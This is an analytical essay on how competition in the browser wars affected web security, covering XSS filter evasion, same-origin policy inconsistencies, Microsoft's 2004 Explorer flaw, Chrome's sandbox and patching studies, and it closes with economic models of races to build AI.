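- An attacker puts a line break in the middle of the word "JavaScript" in the address of an image. A filter that searches for the whole word finds nothing, but some browsers ignore the break and run the code.
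- An attacker leaves out the tag that should end a script. A filter that looks for complete scripts can miss it. Most browsers add the missing tag and run the script.
- An attacker attaches stray characters to the tag that begins a script. Firefox ran the script anyway, though other browsers did not.

To make the filter safe, its author would have to know every repair that every browser makes, and nobody had a full list. According to Zalewski, one website collected more than 50,000 reports of injection flaws in under two years. That total does not show how many of the flaws depended on a repair. Zalewski blames the problem partly on lax and poorly documented parsing, and partly on the basic structure of HTML, which mixes code with text.

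*XSS-FP* (2012) showed that browsers' repairs still differed enough for a website to identify a visitor's browser by them. These differences were harder to fake than a user-agent string. By then, some ways of injecting scripts came from the HTML specification, so a browser could be open to attack because its makers had followed it.

Browser makers eventually agreed on how to repair malformed pages. The HTML specification allows a browser to stop at an error, but in practice browsers follow its recovery procedure precisely, according to *Experience Report* (2015), a paper about the experimental browser engine Servo. A malformed page now produces the same result in every browser. People who write filters can copy this one published procedure, although their filters can still be fooled.

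### One policy, several versions

The same-origin policy also grew in pieces. Its basic test compares three parts of two pages' addresses: the protocol (such as http or the encrypted https), the host name (such as www.example.com) and the port, a number that separates different services on one computer. If all three match, a script on one page may read the other. But browser makers wrote a slightly different test for each new feature. Zalewski describes the versions in use around 2009:

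| Feature | What had to match |
|---|---|
| Scripts reading another page | Protocol, host name and port, though Explorer ignored the port |
| Scripts requesting data from a server | Protocol, host name and port, in Explorer too |
| Cookies | Host name, or a wider group of names if the site chose one, but not protocol or port |
| Flash programs | Protocol, host name and port, unless the other site had published a file giving permission |
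| Java applets | Roughly the basic test, but two host names at one numerical address could count as the same site |

Browsers also disagreed about details within each version. Zalewski tested nine browsers, and these are some of the results for the newer ones:

| Test | Explorer 8 | Firefox 3 | Safari | Opera | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a page saved on the user's disk read unrelated files there? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
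| Can a page declare that its domain is just an ending such as "com"? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can a script overwrite a cookie that the site has put off limits to scripts? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can a file labelled as plain text open as a web page? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

A website builder who tested a defence in Firefox could not assume that it worked in Safari.

The rules for cookies and for scripts contradict each other even within a single browser. Suppose a university hosts Ann's pages at uni.edu/ann and Bob's at uni.edu/bob. Ann's site sets a cookie and restricts it to addresses that begin with uni.edu/ann, so the browser will not send it with requests for Bob's pages. But the script rule ignores everything after the host name, so Bob can put a script on his page that opens Ann's page in a frame and reads her visitor's cookie.

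Attempts to add protection could run into the same trouble. Microsoft introduced HttpOnly, a label that hides a cookie from scripts. But scripts can also use a browser feature called XMLHttpRequest to request data from a server and read the technical headers of the reply, which can contain the hidden cookie. *On the Incoherencies in Web Browser Access Control Policies* (Singh, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2010) reported that Explorer 8 blocked access to the cookie through one header but not through another. This fits a warning in an extract from Zalewski's later book, published by iTnews, that older mechanisms are likely to defeat a new control that draws finer distinctions than they do.

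A feature called document.domain added to the confusion by letting a page at mail.example.com declare itself part of example.com. The page could then exchange data with any other page under example.com that did the same, including one that an attacker had taken over. The declaration changed which pages a script could read but not which cookies it could use, so the browser treated the page as part of example.com when it read other pages and as mail.example.com when it used cookies.

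### How many sites would break?

Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, wanted to know which unsafe features a browser maker could remove without breaking too many websites. They built a modified version of Explorer 8 that recorded every feature a website used, and ran it on the 100,000 most popular sites. On each site the program opened the home page, followed up to five random links and filled in a search form if it found one. It collected usable data from 89,222 sites.

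| Feature | Sites using it |
|---|---|
| Scripts reading cookies | 81% |
| Pages changing their domain with document.domain | 1.9% |
| Transparent frames laid over another site's frame | 1.2% |
| Scripts reading cookies from a server's reply | 0.30% |
| Twelve functions that control things belonging to the user, such as the clipboard or window size | 0.80% in total |

The percentages measure use, and Singh and colleagues assumed that any site using a feature would break without it. That overstates the damage, since some sites would have lost only a decoration. But the program also missed some uses because it could not log in to sites or buy anything. Only 1.9% of the 89,222 sites changed their domain, but 18 of the top 100 did, so a browser maker who removed that feature would have angered far more people than expected from the average.

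Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, tested whether sites broke when browser features were disabled. They sorted the features that Firefox 43 offered to scripts into 74 groups, each based on a published standard, and disabled one group at a time. For each group they chose up to 40 sites that used it. Two students separately spent a minute on each site with the normal browser and a minute with the group disabled, and counted the site as broken if they could no longer do what they had done before. The students made 1,684 comparisons, and their scores agreed about 97% of the time.

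The researchers then multiplied the share of tested sites that broke by the share of the 10,000 most popular sites that used the group. For example, if 10% of popular sites use a group of features and 10% of those break without it, removing the group breaks 1% of popular sites.

More than 60% of the groups could be removed without any effect that the students noticed. Counting uses would have made the drawing feature Canvas look indispensable, because nearly 70% of popular sites used it, but none of the tested sites broke without it. Some sites use Canvas to identify visitors' browsers, and visitors don't notice when that stops working.

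Snyder and colleagues estimated the danger of each group by counting lines of code, published attacks and vulnerabilities reported since 2010. WebGL, which draws three-dimensional graphics, had 22 vulnerabilities rated high or severe, yet fewer than 1% of popular sites needed it. One of the basic standards for changing a page had no reported vulnerabilities, and 89% of sites needed it.

Blocking 15 groups disabled the code behind 52% of the past vulnerabilities, but broke about 7% of the 175 very popular sites tested and 4% of 155 others. Blocking 45 groups disabled the code behind 72% of the vulnerabilities, but broke about 16% of the very popular sites and 12% of the others. Regular users would probably have noticed more damage, because the students did not log in and a minute is too short to find everything a site does. Past vulnerabilities are also an imperfect guide to future ones.

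### Hard to remove, or only risky?

These results support part of the claim that early designs become hard to remove. Scripts that read cookies are a clear case because, with 81% of sites using them, no browser maker could simply turn them off. Browsers' repair of faulty HTML is probably another.

Removing many other features would have harmed few sites. But Snyder and colleagues note that browser makers are very wary of removing anything, even a feature that only a tiny fraction of websites use. This caution makes commercial sense, because a company that removes a feature gets complaints at once, while its users can't see the attacks the removal prevents. Singh and colleagues called compatibility with existing websites "paramount" in a market they described as highly competitive. Competition therefore helped to preserve the workarounds as well as create them.

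The study of Firefox is weaker evidence about the 1990s because most of the features it tested are newer than the first browser war. But it does show that browser makers kept adding features that few sites needed.

Browser makers could also make an old design safer without removing it. This was easiest when they all adopted the same rules, as they did for guessing file types and repairing HTML. They rarely removed a feature outright, but Mozilla did remove one from Firefox that let websites read the charge of a visitor's battery. Researchers had described several ways to abuse it, and although about 23% of popular sites used it, Snyder's testers found none that needed it.

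## Was competition to blame, or the monopoly that followed?

Browsers did not become safer once the race between Netscape and Microsoft ended, as they should have if the race had caused the insecurity. The race was over by 2001, when Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6, and no strong rival appeared until Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. By one count, Explorer had a publicly known, unpatched security hole on all but seven days of 2004.

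The monopoly does not explain everything either, since researchers found the security holes in JavaScript, Java and ActiveX while the two companies were competing hardest. Comparing the contest (1995 to 2001), Microsoft's dominance (2001 to 2004) and the renewed competition after that gives only a rough test of both explanations, because the number of users and the motives of attackers also changed over those years.

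### Explorer after Microsoft won

Microsoft released six versions of Explorer in the six years to August 2001, then took more than five years to release the seventh. It disbanded the Explorer team shortly after version 6, according to Creative Bloq's interview with Dean Hachamovitch, who later ran the team. In May 2003 another Microsoft manager said that new versions would come only as part of new versions of Windows, and the next of those, Vista, was more than three years away.

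While version 7 was in development, Hachamovitch gave a fuller account in Microsoft's *What have you guys been doing since IE6?* Many of the programmers who had built the browser's foundations moved to a new graphics system for Windows. Others went to instant messaging, Office or the Xbox. Those who stayed made hundreds of special changes for large companies with old internal systems and wrote security patches for three generations of Explorer in many languages. Hachamovitch rejected the suggestion that this was "just plugging holes", but he said that Microsoft had not done enough.

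A manager has reason to describe such work generously, so the admission is stronger evidence than the list. Together they suggest that Microsoft kept patching Explorer but largely stopped redesigning it. That was a serious gap because some of the worst problems, including ActiveX, were design problems.

### The worms and the Gates memo

Accounts of Microsoft's dominance often turn to the worms of the period, which were programs that copied themselves from one computer to the next. The Register's *Web browsers face crisis of security confidence* lists Nimda, Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, and blames them on a lack of diversity and on Microsoft's "deep-seated inattention to security". But only one of the four used the browser:

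- Code Red (2001) attacked Microsoft's software for running websites and infected more than 300,000 computers, as eWeek reports.
- Nimda (2001) spread by email, shared folders and web servers. It also spread through infected web pages, which vulnerable versions of Explorer could run without asking the user.
- Slammer (2003) attacked Microsoft's database software.
- Blaster (2003) attacked a networking service in Windows.

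The worms are therefore poor evidence about the browser monopoly. Code Red even counts slightly against blaming monopoly, because it attacked Microsoft's web server software, which was insecure even though it trailed the free program Apache in the market.

The worms changed Microsoft's priorities. On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints in full. Gates wrote that the company had won customers in the past by adding features, but that when it now had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft was already training all its developers to write safer code, and Gates promised a thorough security review of Windows within months.

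Netscape had almost no users left by the time Gates wrote his memo, so no browser rival prompted it. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", a worm that spread by email. Gates's own reasons were partly commercial. He wanted businesses to adopt .NET, Microsoft's new system for building online software, and he thought people would refuse if they did not trust it.

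The memo also suggests that Microsoft put features ahead of security more from general habit than in response to Netscape. Gates was describing how the company had developed all its software, including products such as Windows that had no close competitor.

Some readers doubted that much would change. The Register's reporter scoffed at Gates's example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had made only after years of public embarrassment. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security that the memo was a start, but that security had steadily worsened during the decade Microsoft ignored it. Explorer's users did not get a major improvement until August 2004.

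### The attack of June 2004

Explorer sorted pages into zones and trusted some zones more than others. It gave pages from the internet limited powers, but it trusted files on the user's own disk, which belonged to the "Local Machine Zone". In June 2004 attackers were using a flaw that let a web page pass itself off as a local file. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft Internet Explorer does not properly validate source of redirected frame* (2004) explains how it worked:

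1. The user visits a page that contains a frame, and a script in the frame opens a dialog box.
2. The attacker's server redirects the frame to a file on the user's disk, such as a Windows help page.
3. Explorer should now treat the frame as local and keep the attacker's script out of it. But the dialog box still has a record of the frame's original site, and Explorer relies on that record.
4. The script puts its own code into the frame. Explorer runs the code with the trust it gives local files, and the code can install programs.

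A column in Datamation describes how Russian hackers broke into hundreds if not thousands of company websites, so that just visiting one could infect a computer. Microsoft had confirmed the flaw they used more than two weeks before a news report in Datamation, and still had no patch when the report appeared.

According to that report, the government's computer emergency team (CERT) was warning people to stop using Explorer. CERT's published advice was milder. Its note listed "Use a different web browser" last of seven suggestions, after measures such as turning off scripts and reading email as plain text. CERT also warned that some websites would work less well in another browser, and that switching would not remove Explorer from Windows, where other programs could still use its code.

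CERT suggested switching browsers partly because of weaknesses in Explorer's zones, in ActiveX, in the way Explorer determined file types, and in Dynamic HTML, which let scripts change a page after it had loaded. Microsoft had added most of these in versions 3 and 4, while it was catching up with Netscape and before Explorer became dominant. CERT also noted that Windows and the browser were so closely integrated that a flaw in Explorer often gave an attacker significant access to the operating system.

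In *Microsoft and Internet Explorer* (Schneier on Security, 2006), Schneier blamed Explorer's integration into Windows, "an anti-competitive maneuver against Netscape", for enormous problems from which Microsoft had still not recovered. Nicholas Weaver replied beneath the post that a less integrated Explorer would have been just as insecure, because the real problem was active content and complexity. CERT's list partly supports both views. Either way, criminals in 2004 were exploiting designs that Microsoft had chosen during the race and then left in place for about seven years.

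Microsoft finally changed some of those designs in Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004. It switched off scripts and ActiveX controls in the Local Machine Zone, so an attacker who got into the zone could no longer install a program by the standard methods. This protected people even against undiscovered flaws. The update also blocked pop-up windows and made it harder to install software with a careless click.

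The service pack appeared three months before Firefox 1.0, so Microsoft carried out a substantial security redesign while it was dominant. Test versions of Firefox were already attracting attention, but Microsoft had begun the work well before then. However, the redesign came 31 months after Gates's memo, and people with older versions of Windows did not get it.

### How long users went unprotected

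Two counts from these years measure how often people were using a browser with a known hole that had no patch. Schneier on Security's *Internet Explorer Sucks* summarises a study of 2004 that tracked Explorer, Firefox and Opera, a smaller browser from Norway. TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007) quotes the journalist Brian Krebs's count for 2006.

| What the researchers counted | Explorer | Firefox | Opera |
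|---|---|---|---|
| Days in 2004 with a publicly announced, remotely exploitable hole and no patch | 359 | 56 (26 on Windows) | 65 |
| Days in 2006 with a critical unpatched hole and public code for exploiting it | 284 | 9 | not given |

The rows do not show whether Explorer improved, because Krebs used a stricter test for 2006. A hole that somebody had announced without publishing working attack code would count in 2004 but not in 2006. Comparing browsers within each year is more useful.

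Criminals were using unpatched Internet Explorer flaws to steal personal and financial data on at least 98 days of 2006, according to iTnews' *Internet Explorer 'unsafe' for 284 days in 2006* (2007). Krebs drew on data from Microsoft and interviews with security researchers.

Explorer had about 80% of users, which surely gave attackers more reason to look for its flaws, but that does not explain why known flaws stayed open for so long. People were finding plenty of flaws in Mozilla's browsers too. The security company Symantec reported 47 in the first half of 2006, which led to headlines that Explorer was safer. But as eWeek's *IE More Secure Than Firefox?* pointed out, the same report found that Mozilla's users were exposed for one day on average and Explorer's for nine.

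These figures fit the view that Microsoft had grown slow while it had no rival, but they also show that a new rival did not quickly speed it up. Firefox had been competing with Explorer for more than a year when 2006 began. Netscape had replaced Navigator 2.0 within four weeks in 1996, at the height of the race. Companies racing each other may ship more security flaws and still patch them promptly.

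### What Firefox and Chrome changed

On 15 February 2005, three months after Firefox 1.0, Microsoft dropped its plan to release new versions of Explorer only with new versions of Windows and announced Explorer 7 for Windows XP. In the post announcing it, *IE7*, Dean Hachamovitch credited customers, who had told Microsoft that the service pack was an improvement but "We want more, sooner." Many commenters credited Firefox instead.

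The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company has more reason to act on a complaint when the customer can leave. One commenter had made Firefox the default browser at his company the week before. Internet Explorer's share fell from about 96% in 2002 to about 85% at the time of the Creative Bloq interview, and Microsoft released version 7 six days before Mozilla released Firefox 2.0.

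Google went further when it released Chrome in 2008. Browser makers had mostly tried to remove flaws from their code, but Google's engineers assumed that some would always remain. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) described perfect code as "almost impossible to achieve" in a project of that size. The engineers therefore put the most exposed part of the browser in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can do little harm even if an attacker takes control of it.

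Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), describe the design. Chrome has two main parts. The rendering engine reads web pages, runs their scripts and turns them into pictures of the page. The browser kernel puts those pictures on the screen, stores cookies and passwords, and deals with the network and the disk. Only the rendering engine is in the sandbox. Suppose that an attacker has found a flaw in the code that decodes images:

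1. The user opens a page with a specially made image, and the attacker's code takes over the rendering engine.
2. The code tries to read a tax return on the user's disk. Windows refuses, because Chrome has given the rendering engine almost no permissions.
3. The code asks the browser kernel for the file instead. The kernel keeps a list of the files that the user has chosen to upload, and the tax return is not on it, so the kernel refuses too.

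In an older browser, the attacker would have had all the user's permissions after the first step and could have read the file or installed a program.

On Windows, Google's engineers built the sandbox from features of the operating system. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) lists a restricted security token that removes permissions from the rendering engine, a separate invisible desktop that keeps it away from other programs' windows, and a "job object" that further limits what it can do.

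To estimate how much Chrome's sandbox would help, Barth and colleagues examined 129 vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed in Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year. They found that 54 let an attacker run any code, and that the sandbox would have contained 38 of those, or about 70%. All three researchers worked for Google at the time, and they were judging where flaws in other browsers would have fallen in Chrome. They acknowledged that an attacker who took over the rendering engine could still steal every website's cookies and read saved passwords. They also noted that plug-ins such as Flash normally ran outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, because existing websites depended on them.

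Some academic researchers had earlier proposed browsers with stronger internal separation, but their designs broke existing websites. Google chose a weaker separation designed to work with existing websites unchanged, and its engineers visited the 500 most popular sites by hand to fix whatever failed.

Chrome also installed its own updates. It checked for a new version in the background, downloaded it without asking, and switched to it the next time the user restarted the browser. Other browser makers had left more of this to their users, with poor results. Hines (2008), in *Browsers Represent Bane of Security*, reports a study by researchers from Google, IBM and a Swiss laboratory of how many people used the latest, most secure version of their browser on any day between January 2007 and June 2008:

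| Browser | Users with the latest version, at most |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 83.3% |
| Safari | 65.3% |
| Opera | 56.1% |
| Explorer | 47.6% |

With an estimated 577 million Explorer users, that left at least 300 million people without protection that Microsoft had already written. Some of the gap reflects differences between the users. Hines notes that many Firefox users had sought out their browser and knew more about computers, while most Explorer users had simply found it on their machines. Silent updates helped most with users who would never have thought about updating. *The Attack of the Clones*, a later study of how quickly people's computers received patches, also lists automatic updating among the factors that affected the speed. It found that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had a patch by the time attack code for the flaw came out.

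Rivals did not always put security first, however. Explorer 8 had a "protected mode" on Windows Vista that separated the browser from the rest of the system. Mozilla considered adding something similar to Firefox 3 but left it out. Its security chief, Window Snyder, told The Register that it was a significant change and "just didn't fit into Firefox 3." Netscape had reasoned similarly in 1995, when it shipped whatever was ready by the deadline. Competition did not rid Explorer of dangerous flaws, either. In 2012, the CERT Coordination Center again advised people to consider a different browser until Microsoft had patched a security hole.

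### What the patching studies found

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that software companies released patches faster when they had more competitors. They used data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. Different companies' products often contain the same flaw, for example because they share some code, so the economists compared how long each company took to patch flaws that affected few companies and flaws that affected many.

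This effect appeared among direct rivals, but also among companies that shared a flaw without selling competing products. A database company does not lose customers to the maker of an email program, so rivalry cannot be the whole reason. A likely explanation is that the first company to publish a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts the other companies' customers at risk and gives those companies a reason to hurry.

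Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied only browsers and found nearly the opposite. The data cover 586 flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari that outsiders reported and the companies patched between 2007 and 2016. Companies took an average of 100 days to release a patch after learning about a flaw. Jo estimated how this time varied with the number of companies that had more than 0.5% of users, which ranged from four to eight. The estimate controls for the severity and type of the flaw, the age of the software, the company and the date.

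With one fewer company in the market, patches came about five days sooner. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports an effect in the same direction for 2009 to 2018. Jo's explanation is that a company with fewer rivals can win a larger share of users by improving its product, so it has more reason to try.

The effect appears to reverse for a company that dominates the market. Jo's estimates imply that each time a rival left, a company with at least 40% of users took about a fifth longer to patch, and a company with at least half of users took over 50% longer. Jo also concludes that dominant companies are generally slower to patch, but the estimates support this only for periods when five or fewer companies remained.

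The results on dominance are fragile. They were statistically significant under only one of Jo's two methods, and only about 50 of the 586 flaws involved a company with at least half of users. Explorer also accounted for 441 of the flaws, so the study describes Microsoft far better than it describes browser makers as a group.

Jo found that publicity had a much larger effect. The programmes that passed on the reports normally published each flaw after three to six months, whether or not a patch existed. When they kept to that schedule, patches came around 50 days sooner. Some of this is circular, because the programmes also published a flaw once the company had patched it, so a quick patch could make publication punctual. Even if much of the difference is circular, a deadline set by outsiders may have mattered more than one additional competitor.

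The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Jo's browser makers always had at least three rivals, and comparing six rivals with seven reveals little about the difference between one and none. Neither study covers the first browser war. Both also measure how fast companies repaired flaws, while the charge against Netscape and Microsoft is that they shipped too many. Competition could easily lead companies to ship more flaws and also repair them faster. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a formal model in which a competing company releases a buggier product earlier and invests more in patching it.

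### How much blame belongs to the race?

Some of the insecurity would have arisen without a race. In an undivided browser, one flaw can expose everything the user has, and Barth and colleagues trace that design to Mosaic in 1993, before Netscape existed. Netscape also could not have given most of its users a sandbox like Chrome's in 1996, because Windows 95 had no permissions system that would let a browser restrict part of itself. Once Windows XP introduced one to home users in 2001, Microsoft had the means, the money and no rival to hurry it, but it offered nothing comparable until Vista. This is probably the best evidence that a company without competitors will not necessarily spend the extra time on safety.

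Attackers also changed. In the 1990s, most people who broke browsers were researchers and hobbyists who wanted to prove a point. By 2008, the study that Hines reports described "profit-motivated cyber-criminals" who had rapidly taken up browser attacks to install malicious software. Hachamovitch told Creative Bloq that security had been a less critical issue in 2001. The same flaw could do far more damage in 2004 than in 1997, even if Explorer itself had become no worse.

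Microsoft's market share made flaws in Explorer more harmful, whether or not the company neglected security. According to the Datamation column, an attack on Explorer could reach 95% of web users in 2004. Its writer argued that criminals would have had much less incentive if they had needed separate code for each of ten browsers. Jo cites a 2003 report in which Schneier and other security experts similarly warned about relying on a single system. More competitors can therefore reduce the harm from a flaw even when none of them writes safer software.

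The case for blaming competition is strongest for a few decisions, such as releasing Explorer 3 without a same-origin policy and building the browser into Windows, which was still helping attackers in 2004. But competition does not explain why Microsoft left that design and others like it alone after it had won. Microsoft acted when neglect put it at risk of losing business customers' trust in 2002 and users to Firefox in 2005. Such pressure works only on dangers that customers notice. Few users left Explorer over third-party cookies, and it went on accepting them.

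## When does competition lead developers to neglect safety?

The browser war can support a prediction about AI only when combined with a theory of when competition leads developers to neglect safety. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several. In most of these theories, delay puts a developer at a disadvantage in a race, but the theories differ in their assumptions about who suffers when a product fails. The browser war fits some of those assumptions much better than others.

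### When somebody else bears the loss

The best-known argument comes from *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), in which the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson started from fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. Anderson concluded that problems are likely whenever the people who could protect a system don't bear the losses if it fails.

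Software companies also have a strong reason to hurry. A product such as Windows becomes more useful as more people use it, because developers write programs for the system with the most users. A company that gets far enough ahead may take nearly the whole market, and its customers then find switching expensive. Anderson thought it "perfectly rational" in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The company must win over developers too, and strict security makes their work harder, so it has a reason to leave security out or make it easy to bypass.

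Buyers do little to correct this because they can't judge security. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers realise this, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars sell.

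Much of this fits the browser market. Gates described the same feedback loop in the 1995 memo, ActiveX attracted developers because it did not confine their programs, and the losses from a stolen password fell mainly on users and their banks. The used-car comparison fits less well because most people got their browsers free, so there was no price to fall. But a browser maker that spent more on security still had no easy way to prove it to users.

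Anderson's argument also applies after the race is over. A company has little reason to get its product right by version 3, or even by version 6, if its customers are locked in and bear the losses themselves. Anderson's evidence is a collection of examples, and the banks in those four countries surely differed in more than the burden of proof. The idea still led to further research. The first workshop on the economics of information security took place in June 2002, and researchers' studies have since influenced government policy, as Anderson recalls in *Security Economics*.

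### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about an AI race into a mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
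3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much a team gains by skimping on safety. Skill usually decides the race when µ is large, but the most reckless team wins when µ is close to 0.

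Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a reason to drop to 0.79:

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, because the AI works 80% of the time and the team gets nothing from a rival's success. The gain is about 0.008.
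- The team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point more likely to end in disaster. The cost is about 0.005.

The rival reasons the same way, and both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss from cutting further are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller.

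Suppose the first team has a capability of 0.8 and the second 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that capability in this example. The first team wins with a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If both capabilities are public, the first team knows that its rival could score 0.5 by dropping every precaution. To match that score, it cuts its own safety level to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

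Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, capability range doubled (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

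Lower enmity between teams (e) always reduces the danger, and so does a larger role for skill (µ). The danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

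The model shows how a close contest can push both sides into taking more risk, and by August 1996 Netscape and Microsoft were closely matched. But browser makers had no finish line and no single disaster, and they could patch a flaw after release. More importantly, the winner in the model loses everything in a disaster, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution, which Microsoft did not do after 2001. The model explains why developers might take risks that threaten themselves, but most of the harm from insecure browsers fell on other people.

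### Releasing early or waiting

In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when two companies will release a product that may be unsafe. Their model has two periods. A company that releases in the first period immediately learns whether its product is safe. If it isn't, the company withdraws it and pays for part of the damage. A company that waits can test its product privately, though the tests may miss a danger. If both companies end up selling safe products, the one that released early keeps more than half the market. The products are similar, so if one is unsafe, the other may well be too.

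The economists focus on products that lose money on average in the first period, because even two cooperating companies would release other products immediately. They define a race to the bottom as a case where both companies release early although their joint profit would be highest if neither did.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a safe product earns $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million, and each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Testing is perfect, so waiting would remove the risk. A company that releases early and alone loses $10 million on average in the first period, but it gets 70% of the later market instead of 50%. The extra share is worth $20 million if both products are safe. If the products are moderately similar, the chance that both are safe is about 33%, so the advantage is worth about $6.5 million on average.

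- If the rival waits, releasing early costs $10 million and gains $6.5 million, so the company waits too.
- If the rival releases, the two split the market and the expected loss. Releasing now costs only $5 million and still gains $6.5 million, so the company releases.

Both companies would be better off waiting, but each will release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to fear of missing out. If the company that released first could keep 90% of the market, its advantage would be worth about $13 million, and each company would release early regardless of what the other did. If it could keep only 60%, the advantage would be worth about $3 million, and both would wait.

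Similarity between the products makes the race more likely, because it raises the chance that both are safe and that the companies will have to share a market later. But when tests are poor and the products are nearly identical, each company would rather let the other find out whether they are dangerous, so both may hold back even when releasing would raise their joint profit.

Liability solves only part of the problem. Suppose a safe product brings its maker $100 million and its customers $300 million, while an unsafe one does $1 billion of damage. The maker gets a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the damage, or $250 million. Two companies deciding together would then choose what is best for society, but each might still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest either weakening the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting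 AI models that anyone can download, or regulating releases directly.

Netscape's rush to ship JavaScript by its deadline seems to fit this model, and Microsoft's copying of JavaScript gave the two browsers similar risks. The model fits poorly on withdrawal, since browser makers could not easily remove a feature once websites used it. Liability is a larger mismatch. If browser makers paid almost nothing for the harm their flaws caused, as Anderson's argument suggests, early release was profitable from the start. In the model, such companies release early even when they cooperate, and so does a monopolist. The race would then have made little difference to the timing, and the lack of liability would be mostly to blame. A race could still have hurt users by reducing how much each company spent on safety, which the model does not cover.

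### An experiment with 338 players

Models rest on assumptions about how people respond to incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such assumptions with people recruited online. They paired players, each representing a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe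 development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules made it tempting to edge ahead. These are the average earnings in a race of nine rounds:

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always choose unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |
| One chooses unsafe once, the other never | 109 for the first | 103 for the first | 99 for the first |

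Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

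The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that players copied each other. In the simpler analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafe, which would turn a 50% chance into about 70%. Part of this increase may have arisen only because some pairs were more reckless throughout. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen safe, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

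The claim in the title has less support. Each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen safe, and the effect was significant in only one version of the analysis. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

Microsoft acted like a player who is behind when it copied JavaScript without the same-origin policy. Netscape fits this pattern less well, because it rushed out JavaScript while it had most of the market. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas the browser makers put millions of users at risk.

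### When competition makes products safer

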